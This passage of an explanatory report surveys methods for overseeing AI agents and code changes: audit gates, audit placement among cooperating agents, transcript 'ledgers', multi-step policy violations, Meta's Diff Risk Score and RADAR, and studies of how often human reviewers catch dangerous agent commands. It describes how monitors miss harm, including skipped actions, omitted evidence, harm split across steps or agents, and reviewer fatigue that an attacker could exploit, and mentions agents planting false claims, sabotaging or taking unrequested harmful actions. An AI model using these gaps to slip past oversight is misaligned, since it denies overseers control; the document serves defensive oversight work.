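The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing but missed 22 harmful runs instead of 15. With the same number of tokens, an overseer could cover about three times as many runs. An overseer who had only enough tokens to fully audit a third of the runs would find far more harm by using the gate on all of them.

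The results varied a lot between datasets:

| Data | Recall before → after tuning | False alarm rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning (80 runs) | 47.5% → 95.0% | 5.0% → 7.5% |
| Validation (74 runs) | 31.7% → 78.0% | 12.1% → 24.2% |
| Test (149 runs) | 37.0% → 72.8% | 13.2% → 5.9% |

Recall roughly doubled in each case, so some of the benefit of tuning clearly carries over to new tasks. But the 95% on the tuning data was far too optimistic, as results on training data usually are. The false alarm rate is hard to estimate precisely because there were few harmless runs (24.2% is eight of 33, and 5.9% is four of 68).

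Full auditing caught ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed, and the tuned system must have caught three that full auditing missed. In five of the ten, the gate skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the transcripts recorded only by button number, so no rule could have identified what the agent clicked. The other three were a software upgrade, a call from Python and a final report, and none matched a rule. In the other five runs, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly or found too few suspicious ones to flag the run. Better rules would therefore catch at most half of the ten missed runs.

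The recall also depends on the choice of auditor. Zhang and colleagues used a Claude model, and Anthropic's safeguards sometimes blocked a transcript because of its harmful content. The researchers counted each block as a flag, and 14 of the tuned system's 59 detections came only from these blocks. Without them, recall would be at least 55.6%, compared with at least 64.2% for full auditing. Treating a block as an alarm is sensible in practice, but a team with a different auditor shouldn't expect the same figures.

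### Where to check when agents share work

When several agents work on one task, they use each other's output, so one agent's error can spread to the rest. An overseer who can afford only a few audits has to decide where in this flow they do the most good. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, give each output $u$ an exposure score:

$$w(u) = (\text{rounds since the last audit of its agent}) \times (1 + \text{later outputs that depend on } u).$$

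BRA-Audit places audits where they most reduce the total exposure passed on to later steps. Each audit covers everything that led to the chosen output since the previous check. If the audit finds nothing wrong, later agents can trust that output. Otherwise, the system undoes and repeats only the work since the previous check.

Suppose four agents work in a row, each building on the one before, and the last audit of each was one round ago. Their outputs have exposures of 4, 3, 2 and 1. In a simple chain, the value of an audit is the exposure accumulated so far times the number of later outputs it protects:

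| Audit after agent | Exposure so far | Later outputs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The best place to audit is after the second agent, because the audit then covers two agents' work and can still protect two more. The formula gives no value to checking the final result, which is wrong for an overseer, so BRA-Audit always audits that result in the last round.

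Wang and colleagues told a fifth of the agents to insert false claims or misleading evidence. This cut the average score on a set of coordination tasks from 0.82 to 0.44, and BRA-Audit brought it back to 0.82. BRA-Audit used 17% to 41% fewer tokens across three kinds of task than the two most thorough alternatives, which usually scored slightly higher.

Choosing the audit points at random also worked fairly well. When 40% of the possible points were audited, accuracy on 150 reasoning questions was 82% with random placement and 86% with BRA-Audit, a difference of about six questions. The gap was larger on an open-ended research task, where random placement scored 0.82 and BRA-Audit scored 0.90.

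More auditing also produced more false alarms. On runs with no attack, the false alarm rate was zero when Wang and colleagues audited 20% of the points, about 5% at 40%, and 12% to 16% when they audited everything. But they measured success mainly by whether the agents completed the task. An agent that leaked data while still completing the task wouldn't have lowered the score, so the study provides little evidence about concealed harm.

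### One summary for many checks

An overseer may need to check the same transcript against several rules, including some that didn't exist when the agent did the work. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids rereading the transcript each time. One model turns the transcript into a "ledger", a factual account of what the agent did, without being given the rules that will apply. Another model then checks each rule using only the ledger.

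On one set of long transcripts, writing a ledger took about 32,000 tokens and each check of it took 2,100, while rereading the transcript took about 30,000. A ledger is cheaper once the number of checks $k$ satisfies

$$k > \frac{\text{cost of writing}}{\text{cost of rereading} - \text{cost of checking the ledger}} \approx \frac{32{,}000}{30{,}000 - 2{,}100} \approx 1.1,$$

so it pays for itself at the second check. For eight rules, the total was about a fifth of the cost of rereading. The saving disappears if the overseer knows all the rules in advance and can check them in one reading.

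On eight sets of rules, a small model did at least as well with ledgers as with full transcripts, and significantly better on four. Some of the rules combined several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. On these rules, with false alarms held to about 10%, the small model caught 60% of violations from the ledgers and 6% from the transcripts. A larger model that read the transcripts caught 45%. Adding the full action log back to the ledger made the small model worse on these rules, so length seems to be part of the problem.

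Ledgers did worse when the evidence was outside the list of actions. On transcripts of agents operating a computer, the small model's AUC for detecting sabotage was 0.77 with ledgers and 0.90 with the full text, because the ledgers left out evidence in files and command output. They also did worse on rules about what a message said, such as a ban on sharing someone's private information.

If a fact is left out of the ledger, no later check can use it, so the ledger is another first filter that limits what later checks can catch. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original transcripts. They didn't test agents that try to get the ledger's writer to leave something out.

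### Harm that no single action shows

Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and no more than $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is under $100, but the total of $270 breaks the daily limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that some harm can't be detected by any monitor that checks one step at a time. Making such a monitor more accurate wouldn't help, because each purchase is fine by itself.

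They describe four patterns of this kind, each of which needs a check in a different place. All but the first example come from insurance:

| What goes wrong | Example | Where the check belongs |
|---|---|---|
| No step adds up the total | Three $90 purchases break a daily limit of $250 | On a running total |
| The check comes too early | Past losses of $210,000 pass a $250,000 limit, then another $75,000 claim arrives | On the final figure, before the decision takes effect |
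| Several steps each remove a warning | Four warnings shrink to one, and the case no longer reaches the three that require escalation | On the original evidence |
| Summaries lose important details | A loss "under investigation" becomes just a loss | On the original documents |

The last pattern is also a risk for ledgers, particularly if one model summarises another's summary. Each summary can be faithful to the one before it while the final version supports a different decision than the original does.

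Kurady and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how common such cases are. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent that manages a mobile network gradually lowers the priority of emergency services, and each change passes its own check. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a user spreads a destructive instruction over three messages, and its effect is clear only when a reader puts them together.

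A monitor that judges one action at a time can still use earlier context. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's earlier messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, so it could in principle detect the third purchase. The Purdue gate's sequence rules do something similar with almost no computation, but only for sequences that match a rule.

Even a whole transcript may be too small a unit to inspect. If three agents each make one $90 purchase from the same account, they can together exceed its daily spending limit without any single transcript containing a violation. The unit of inspection has to match the rule, which here means a day's spending from one account by every agent with access to it. A program can easily keep that total if it can tell which purchases belong to the same account.

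The first filter has to work on these larger units too. A filter that scores each purchase separately and passes on only the riskiest actions would drop all three, so no later reader could add them up.

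## Risk scores in code review at Meta, Amazon and Google

A risk score saves reading time only if it changes how people read. Google added bug prediction to its code review tool in 2011, but reviewers read code the same way as before. *What's the problem?* (2011), a post by the company's engineers, describes a simple method that ranks files by how many past changes fixed a bug in them. Files in the top 10% got a warning, which the engineers hoped would prompt a longer review or one by someone more expert.

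*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) reports that the deployment led to "no identifiable change in developer behavior". The researchers had consulted volunteer developers beforehand, showing them the files that different algorithms picked out. According to Peters's (2013) review of the paper, the developers wanted the tool to focus on files that were causing trouble now, give an obvious reason for each flag, and offer something they could do about it. The deployed version did the first two, and Lewis and colleagues blame its failure on the lack of the third.

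The warning was also about the file, not the change under review. A careful developer editing a flagged file would see the same warning as a careless one, and fixing another bug would only move the file up the ranking. Boyter (2015) quotes a later comment, apparently by one of the paper's authors, that automated uses such as choosing which tests to run first were probably more promising.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

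Meta built its score so that it could automatically allow safer code changes at times when it used to block most changes. Like many companies, it imposed these code freezes when an outage would be especially costly, such as during the holiday shopping season.

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing which code changes to block. Experts' lists of the riskiest folders covered 27% of past changes and 38% of the changes that had caused a production incident. A logistic regression that flagged the same share of past changes caught 61% of those that had caused an incident. Its strongest signs of risk were an earlier incident in one of the files, code that belonged to a core service, and the number of lines changed.

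*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta then replaced the regression with a language model. The team started with Code Llama, an open model for code, and trained it further on Meta's own code and past changes. They then fine-tuned it on labelled examples, each containing a change's title, test plan and edited code, followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't. The labels are cleaner than those from SZZ because Meta's engineers trace each incident to its cause by hand.

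A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score a new change, a program feeds the model the same kind of text without the digit and looks up the probability of "1", which is the Diff Risk Score. Asking the model to write out a rating would be less reliable, because the model has no fixed scale for comparing changes.

The model's raw score overstates the chance of an incident, because Abreu and colleagues trained it on five harmless changes for every harmful one, while only about one change in 600 causes an incident. With the base-rate correction used earlier for new projects, a raw score of 50% becomes a risk of about 0.8%. Meta works with percentiles, so it doesn't need the correction.

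Abreu and colleagues tested the model on about 181,000 later changes, with 305 incidents among them. The last column follows from their figures:

| Share of changes flagged | Recall, regression | Recall, language model | Flags per incident caught, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Without fine-tuning, a classifier built on the same model did worse than the regression. The fine-tuned model also worked in a second part of Meta whose data it wasn't trained on. There it caught 39% of incidents by flagging 10% of changes, compared with 26% for that organisation's existing regression. This is much better than most cross-project results, though the two organisations share tools and review practices. The score may have improved since, as the typical target is now to catch 60% of incidents by flagging 10% of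 changes.

Even among the riskiest 5% of changes, more than 99% of flags are false alarms. That rate would be unworkable if the system rejected every flagged change, but it can be acceptable if a flag leads only to a delay or a second reviewer.

### A change on its way through RADAR

Meta counted 19 uses of its risk tools in 2025. The most ambitious use since then is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), an automatic approval system Meta built to cope with its growing review queue.

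Take a made-up change that deletes a function nobody uses any more. Its author is RACER, Meta's agent for routine edits, which works from "runbooks". A runbook is a prepared prompt for one kind of task, such as removing dead code. Adams and colleagues describe the checks that such a change has to pass:

1. RADAR identifies the source. A runbook has to qualify separately, because its output varies. If a fixed program with no AI in it had made the edit, RADAR could accept the change without reading it, since people had already vetted the program.
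2. The runbook needs a clean record over the past 60 days, with no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and some minimum number of landed changes. ("Landing" a change means merging it into the shared code.)
3. The runbook must be under its daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.
4. Fixed rules exclude some code altogether, such as open-source projects and code subject to financial reporting law.
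5. The Diff Risk Score must be in the lowest 20% of changes, or the lowest 50% if the runbook is on a list of trusted ones.
6. An AI reviewer reads the change and compares each edit with lists of safe signs, such as dead code removal, and risky ones, such as a logic error. It accepts only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
7. The change lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

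If the change fails a check, a person reviews it. For code that people write, the default threshold is stricter, and only the lowest-risk 5% qualify.

The risk score is less central than the system's name suggests. One organisation within Meta has set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that the score blocks almost nothing, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

The 60-day record is also weak evidence about incidents unless the runbook makes many changes. If an average change causes an incident one time in 600, a runbook needs about 1,800 changes without an incident to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than average. A runbook at the highest cap could land that many in a day, but one capped at 10 a day would need six months.

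### Chosen for low risk

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that reverts were a third as common among the landed changes as among other changes, and incidents were a fiftieth as common. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

They still don't show that skipping human review is safe, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. The test by Abreu and colleagues suggests how much difference selection alone can make. People normally review all code at Meta before it goes live, yet the lower-scoring half of changes caused 35 of the 305 incidents, about an eighth of the other half's incident rate. RADAR selects on much more than the score, so selection could explain most or all of a ratio of one fiftieth.

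The relevant comparison is with the same changes if people had reviewed them. Suppose that other changes cause 200 incidents per 100,000 and RADAR's cause four. The missing number could be almost anything up to about four:

| Incidents per 100,000 changes | If skipping review does no harm | If skipping review quadruples incidents |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR's changes, without human review | 4 | 4 |
| The same changes, with human review | 4 | 1 |
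| Other changes | 200 | 200 |

Meta can observe only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both columns. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is "not a causal estimate".

A footnote in their paper gives more direct evidence. Experts examined all the incidents, apparently to judge whether a human reviewer would have caught the fault, and decided that a reviewer would have caught none of them. Faults tend to look more obvious in hindsight, so this is somewhat reassuring. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, which would be only about 18 at the rates in the 2024 test, and the experts' judgement doesn't cover bugs too small to cause an incident.

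Meta also relaxed RADAR's main threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say this did no harm. However, their evidence is safety ratios that pool all changes from before and after the switch, so the average could hide a recent rise in incidents.

The claimed gains in speed have a similar problem. Median review time was 35% lower for RADAR's changes than for those that people reviewed, but simple changes are probably quicker for people to review too. (Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, which is impossible as stated.)

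Comparisons between years are also hard to interpret. In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta used the regression model to hold back only 16% of changes, and about a third of those were let through once developers gave a reason. Compared with the winter before, 42% more changes landed and there were 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per landed change fell by about two thirds. Mockus and colleagues credit the model, but something else probably contributed to the fall, such as more careful developers or more reliable systems. In their tests on past data, the model had to flag 27% of all changes to catch 61% of those that caused incidents, and the previous winter's freeze had also held changes back.

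Selection can even make review look harmful. In the regression, changes with more reviewers had a higher risk of causing an incident. Mockus and colleagues explain that experienced engineers sense which changes are dangerous and ask more people to check them, but some faults still get through. Meta avoided using measures like this in its live system because developers might have concluded that they should ask for fewer reviews.

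### A randomised trial on the riskiest 5%

A random split avoids this problem, because the two groups of changes start out equally risky on average. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week trial of this kind at Meta, covering 15,794 changes with a Diff Risk Score in the top 5%. About half went through the usual review. For the rest, the system assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code, and showed a prompt if the author tried to land the change without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one. Authors could bypass the prompt by giving a reason.

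This workflow provided the kind of action that Google's warning had lacked. The author could ask a named person for approval, add a way to switch the new code off quickly, or rework the change until its score dropped. The main effects were:

| Measure | Effect of the workflow |
|---|---|
| Changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes that the author abandoned | +13% |
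| Reviewers' comments | +6% |
| Versions of each change | +5% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +1% |
| Time from publication to landing | +0.45% |

These are relative differences. If 30% of changes would normally end up below the threshold, for example, the workflow would raise that to about 33%. The workflow had no significant effect on how often reviewers rejected a change.

The trial is good evidence that a risk score can change what people do while taking very little of their time. It didn't measure incidents, and Paraspatki and colleagues leave the link between the score and incidents for future work. The trial was probably too small to detect a change in incidents. In the 2024 test, slightly under 1% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused an incident. At that rate, each half of the trial would have had about 70 such changes, and only a drop of roughly 40% would have reliably stood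 out from chance.

The 9.56% result is therefore an improvement in risk as predicted by the same model that flagged the changes. Some of it must reflect real improvements, since authors revised their changes more often and got more comments. But scoring below the threshold also removed the need for the extra approval, so an author who learned what lowers the score could avoid the extra review without making the change safer.

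The small rise in reading time suggests that the effect came more from authors' caution than from closer reading. A second trial suggests the same. For two weeks, Paraspatki and colleagues compared two methods of choosing the extra reviewer on 5,372 changes in the riskiest 2.5%. The new method favoured people who had recently worked on the code or with the author. Reading time rose by 11% and the chosen reviewers commented 10% more, but the new method had no detectable effect on the final risk scores.

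### Prime Video's offline test

Amazon's streaming service Prime Video also freezes code changes at times, for example during live football. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could pick out the risky changes, as an alternative to freezing all of them. After an incident, Amazon's engineers must write a report that identifies the change responsible, and the study used these reports to label its data. The data had 149 risky changes and 2,831 safe ones, close to the normal rate at Prime Video, where about 5% of changes lead to such a report.

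The model used 28 features of the change and the code it touched, with nothing about the author or the project's history. It can therefore score changes in a new project without a record of past bugs, and it doesn't rate people. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 measured features such as code complexity, and standard tools counted style violations. XGBoost then combined the results into a score.

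The precision was 92.6% and the recall was 78.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, had about the same recall when asked to judge the changes directly, but its precision was only 16%, even with a few examples to learn from. Leaving out all measures of volume, such as the number of lines added and deleted, did not lower the F1 score, which went from 0.846 to 0.848. In Dao and colleagues' data, size alone was nearly enough to predict review effort. The contrast is further evidence that predicting effort is different from predicting harm.

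The precision seems too high. At Meta's much lower base rate, a model with the same recall and false alarm rate would still have a precision of about 30%, over thirty times the Diff Risk Score's precision when it flags 5% of changes. One possible reason is that Kurup and colleagues split the data at random instead of training on older changes and testing on newer ones. The 149 risky changes also seem to come from only about 100 code reviews, so closely related changes may have ended up in both the training and test data.

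Even if the figures are right, they don't support the suggestion that the model could shrink the freeze "without compromising safety". Suppose that 1,000 changes are waiting during a live event and 50 of them would cause an incident. The model would clear about 957 changes, including 11 of the 50, while a complete freeze would let none through. Clearing the 957 may still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm an outage during a match would do compared with a few days' delay. Kurup and colleagues plan to run the model silently during live events before testing it in a controlled experiment.

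### Adding review and removing it

Meta's trial used the score to add review to the riskiest changes, while RADAR uses it to remove review from the safest. The same scoring error has different consequences in each case:

| Error | When the score adds review | When the score removes review |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless change gets a high score | Somebody spends extra time on it | It gets an ordinary review, so it saves no time |
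| A harmful change gets a low score | It gets an ordinary review, as before | No person reads it |

The main risk of adding review is wasted time. At the rates in the 2024 test, having an extra reviewer spend ten minutes on each of the riskiest 5% of changes would take about 1,500 hours and cover 80 of the 305 changes that cause incidents. The other 225 would get the same review as before. Using the score to remove review can lead to worse results than having no score, so it needs stronger evidence.

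The training data doesn't provide that evidence. Like SZZ labels, it mostly covers what reviewers let through, so the score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident after review. Suppose authors often make mistakes in a certain kind of change, but reviewers always catch them. These changes never cause incidents, so the model learns to give them low scores. They become dangerous only if reviewers stop reading them.

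RADAR has some protection against this. Its AI reviewer may spot the same faults, and a runbook whose changes people often reject can't qualify. But once a runbook qualifies, people see fewer of its changes and have fewer chances to reject them, so its rejection rate could stay low even if its work gets worse.

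## How much human reviewers catch

A ranking helps reviewers find harm only if they notice it in the actions they inspect. In the largest test of how often people notice harm in an agent's work, people answered permission prompts, which a coding agent shows to request approval before it runs a command. They stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study published in August 2026. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary prompt. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, where a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

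The testers would have added little to the classifier. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, so the two together would have caught 943 instead of the classifier's 937.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, though long sessions may have differed from short ones in other ways, such as how fast the tester worked.

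The study's testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. These problems probably can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but developers guarding their own work may well catch more than 13.6%.

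Anthropic has weaker evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

### Permissions, plans and consequences

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone isn't alarming, but many users skip the prompts entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

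Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. One likely reason is that users reviewing a plan can easily judge whether the agent has understood the task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts their other work with a question about a technical detail.

The 39% doesn't show that people are good at finding harm in plans, because the study planted no dangerous plans and many of the rejected ones were probably safe but not what the user wanted. A plan also can't reveal harmful actions the agent decides on later. So it makes sense for people to check the agent's aims in the plan and for automatic monitors to check the routine actions that follow.

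When a person has to judge a single action, the approval prompt can provide more context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only summary totals, but copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. An ordinary prompt would show only an approved recipient and an unremarkable file name.

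They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
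| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further, but only 20 people used each display. After adjustment, the change in unsafe approvals between the last two displays could plausibly be anything from a 20-point drop to a 4-point rise.

### What a transcript tells a code reviewer

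Reviewers also need facts that the code doesn't contain. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) list eleven things that reviewers of agents' changes need to know, and compare them with what a transcript records. They conclude that a transcript fully covers only one, the agent, model and instructions that produced the change. It partly covers most of the others, such as why the change is necessary, which alternatives the agent tried and how it tested the result. It can't supply any specialist knowledge the review requires.

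An agent's transcript may record that every test passed, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the tests exercise the new code and whether the agent wrote them. Estes and colleagues propose a short summary that cites a transcript step for every item and separates the agent's claims from the recorded results. They haven't yet tested it on reviewers.

Displays need to be tested with reviewers because a better display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error,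 they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display.

Programmers can be just as overconfident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the available checks. They fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but time spent still seems a better sign of careful inspection than the reviewer's confidence.

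### Rare harm is easier to miss

With the simplest prompt, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's study. The studies differ in many ways, including how often unsafe requests appeared. Half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, while each paid tester in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

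People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) that made the effect well known. People searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

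The effect also seems to occur among experts doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. About 1% of the scans read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The setting also differed, but one would expect radiologists to be at least as careful when they believe the patients are real.

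*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, but that rarity has no consistent effect on how well they can tell targets from other items. Professionals were no less affected than novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention. Both explanations could apply to people reviewing agent commands that are almost always harmless.

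Rare kinds of target may be especially easy to miss. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who often sees leaked passwords might still overlook an unusual form of sabotage.

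All of these are searches of images, and the effect could be larger or smaller when people read commands or code.

### Coverage times detection

Suppose a reviewer inspects $n$ items. Coverage, $c(n)$, is the probability that a harmful item is among them, and detection, $d(n)$, is the probability that the reviewer notices the harm in a harmful item they inspect. Then

$$\text{harm caught} = \text{total harm} \times c(n) \times d(n).$$

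Reading more items raises coverage, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of the harmful items they read. The extra items are mostly harmless, so harm becomes rarer in what reviewers see, and reviewers also get tired.

To see the effect of rarity alone, take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and suppose that reviewers miss harm at the rates in the 2005 experiment. They can read everything, or only what a filter flags. The two filters below have the measured error rates of auto mode's first stage and of both its stages together:

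| What people read | Items | Harmful items | Share harmful | Detection | Harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 70% | 70 |
| Flags from the first stage | 935 | 93 | 10% | 84% | 78 |
| Flags from both stages | 123 | 83 | 67% | 93% | 77 |

Reviewers catch more harmful actions by reading the 123 items the strict filter passes on than by reading all 10,000, even though the filter drops 17 harmful ones. The looser filter passes on ten more harmful actions but also about 800 more false alarms. Reviewers then have over seven times as much to read and miss a larger share of the harmful actions, so the total they catch hardly changes. If reviewers detect 93% of the harmful actions they see, a filter has to pass on at least 76 of the 100 harmful actions to beat reading everything.

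Fatigue can also make it better to read less. Suppose that 200 requests arrive in a day, and that a reviewer detects 17% of the harm in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, a simplified version of Anthropic's result. The coverage figures are made up, for a risk score of moderate quality:

| Requests read | Coverage | Average detection | Share of harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with the highest scores | 45% | 17% | 7.7% |
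| 50 with the highest scores | 70% | 17% | 11.9% |
| All 200, in order of arrival | 100% | 8% | 8.0% |

The reviewer catches about 50% more harm by reading the 50 top-ranked requests than by reading all 200. This gain depends on the ranking, because 50 random requests would cover only 25% of the harm, and the reviewer would catch 4.3%. If the reviewer instead read all 200 from the highest score down, they would catch 13.4%, because they would tire only towards the end, and those last requests could only add to the total. Reading in ranked order works only for items that can wait, such as finished transcripts.

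These totals are all low because the detection rate is so low. If the reviewer read only 20 requests, and the extra time for each raised the detection rate to 60%, they would catch 27% of the harm. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did better than 60% with the two fullest displays, although harm was far more common in their study.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores the same trade-off in a simulation with 125 agent actions. A language model scores most of the actions for risk, and those above a cut-off go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best cut-off sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% through.

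Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from it, so the simulation doesn't show that real reviewers behave this way. One person labelled all the actions, and two thirds of them count as dangerous, far more than in an ordinary day's work. The simulated reviewer is also unaffected by how rare dangerous actions are, so harmless requests make it less accurate only by tiring it. Even so, an attacker could exploit fatigue. In the simulation, when the guard passed most routine actions to the reviewer, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval.

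### Load caps and planted test cases

A direct response to fatigue is to limit how much each person reviews. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. If more work arrives, it recommends slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. It doesn't specify the maximum. Anthropic's figures suggest that 50 prompts in a session is too many, but a person reading whole code changes would need a different limit.

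An overseer can find the right limit by planting harmful items in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed item could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have found a fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

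Planted items may also improve detection by making harm seem less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. Adding 50 images with planted Ts to 250 ordinary ones, with feedback after each planted one, helped students find more of the ordinary Ts without increasing false alarms. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind was planted. An overseer would therefore need to plant many kinds of harm, including kinds that have never occurred.

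Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people got feedback on every item, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Giving feedback only on planted items avoids this problem.

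Measuring a reviewer's detection rate with planted harmful actions takes many of them. If a reviewer catches six of 20, the estimated rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The planted actions also have to be as hard to spot as real harm, because a reviewer who catches every obvious deletion command may still approve the file of invoice rows.

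## Random inspections and the estimate of what was missed

Planted test cases measure how much harm reviewers overlook in the items they read, but not how much real harm is in the items nobody reads, which make up most of an agent's work. If an overseer inspects only items with high risk scores, harm in low-scoring items is never recorded, and the risk model can't learn from it.

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and their standard example is bail. A risk model for bail should predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime if released. But as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, nobody can observe this for people whom judges kept in jail, so those outcomes are missing from the data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar cases, including financial auditing and content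 moderation.

Overseers of agents have an advantage over judges because they can go back and read a transcript that nobody read the first time. In medicine, a missing outcome can't be checked later. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), treatment decisions hid whether some patients would have recovered, so the researchers had to rely on experts' guesses.

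### Two rounds of retraining

Suppose that agents complete 50,000 runs a month, all about equally long. In 10,000 of them the agent uses credentials, and 2% of these runs are harmful. Of the other 40,000, 1% are harmful. The second group therefore contains 400 of the 600 harmful runs.

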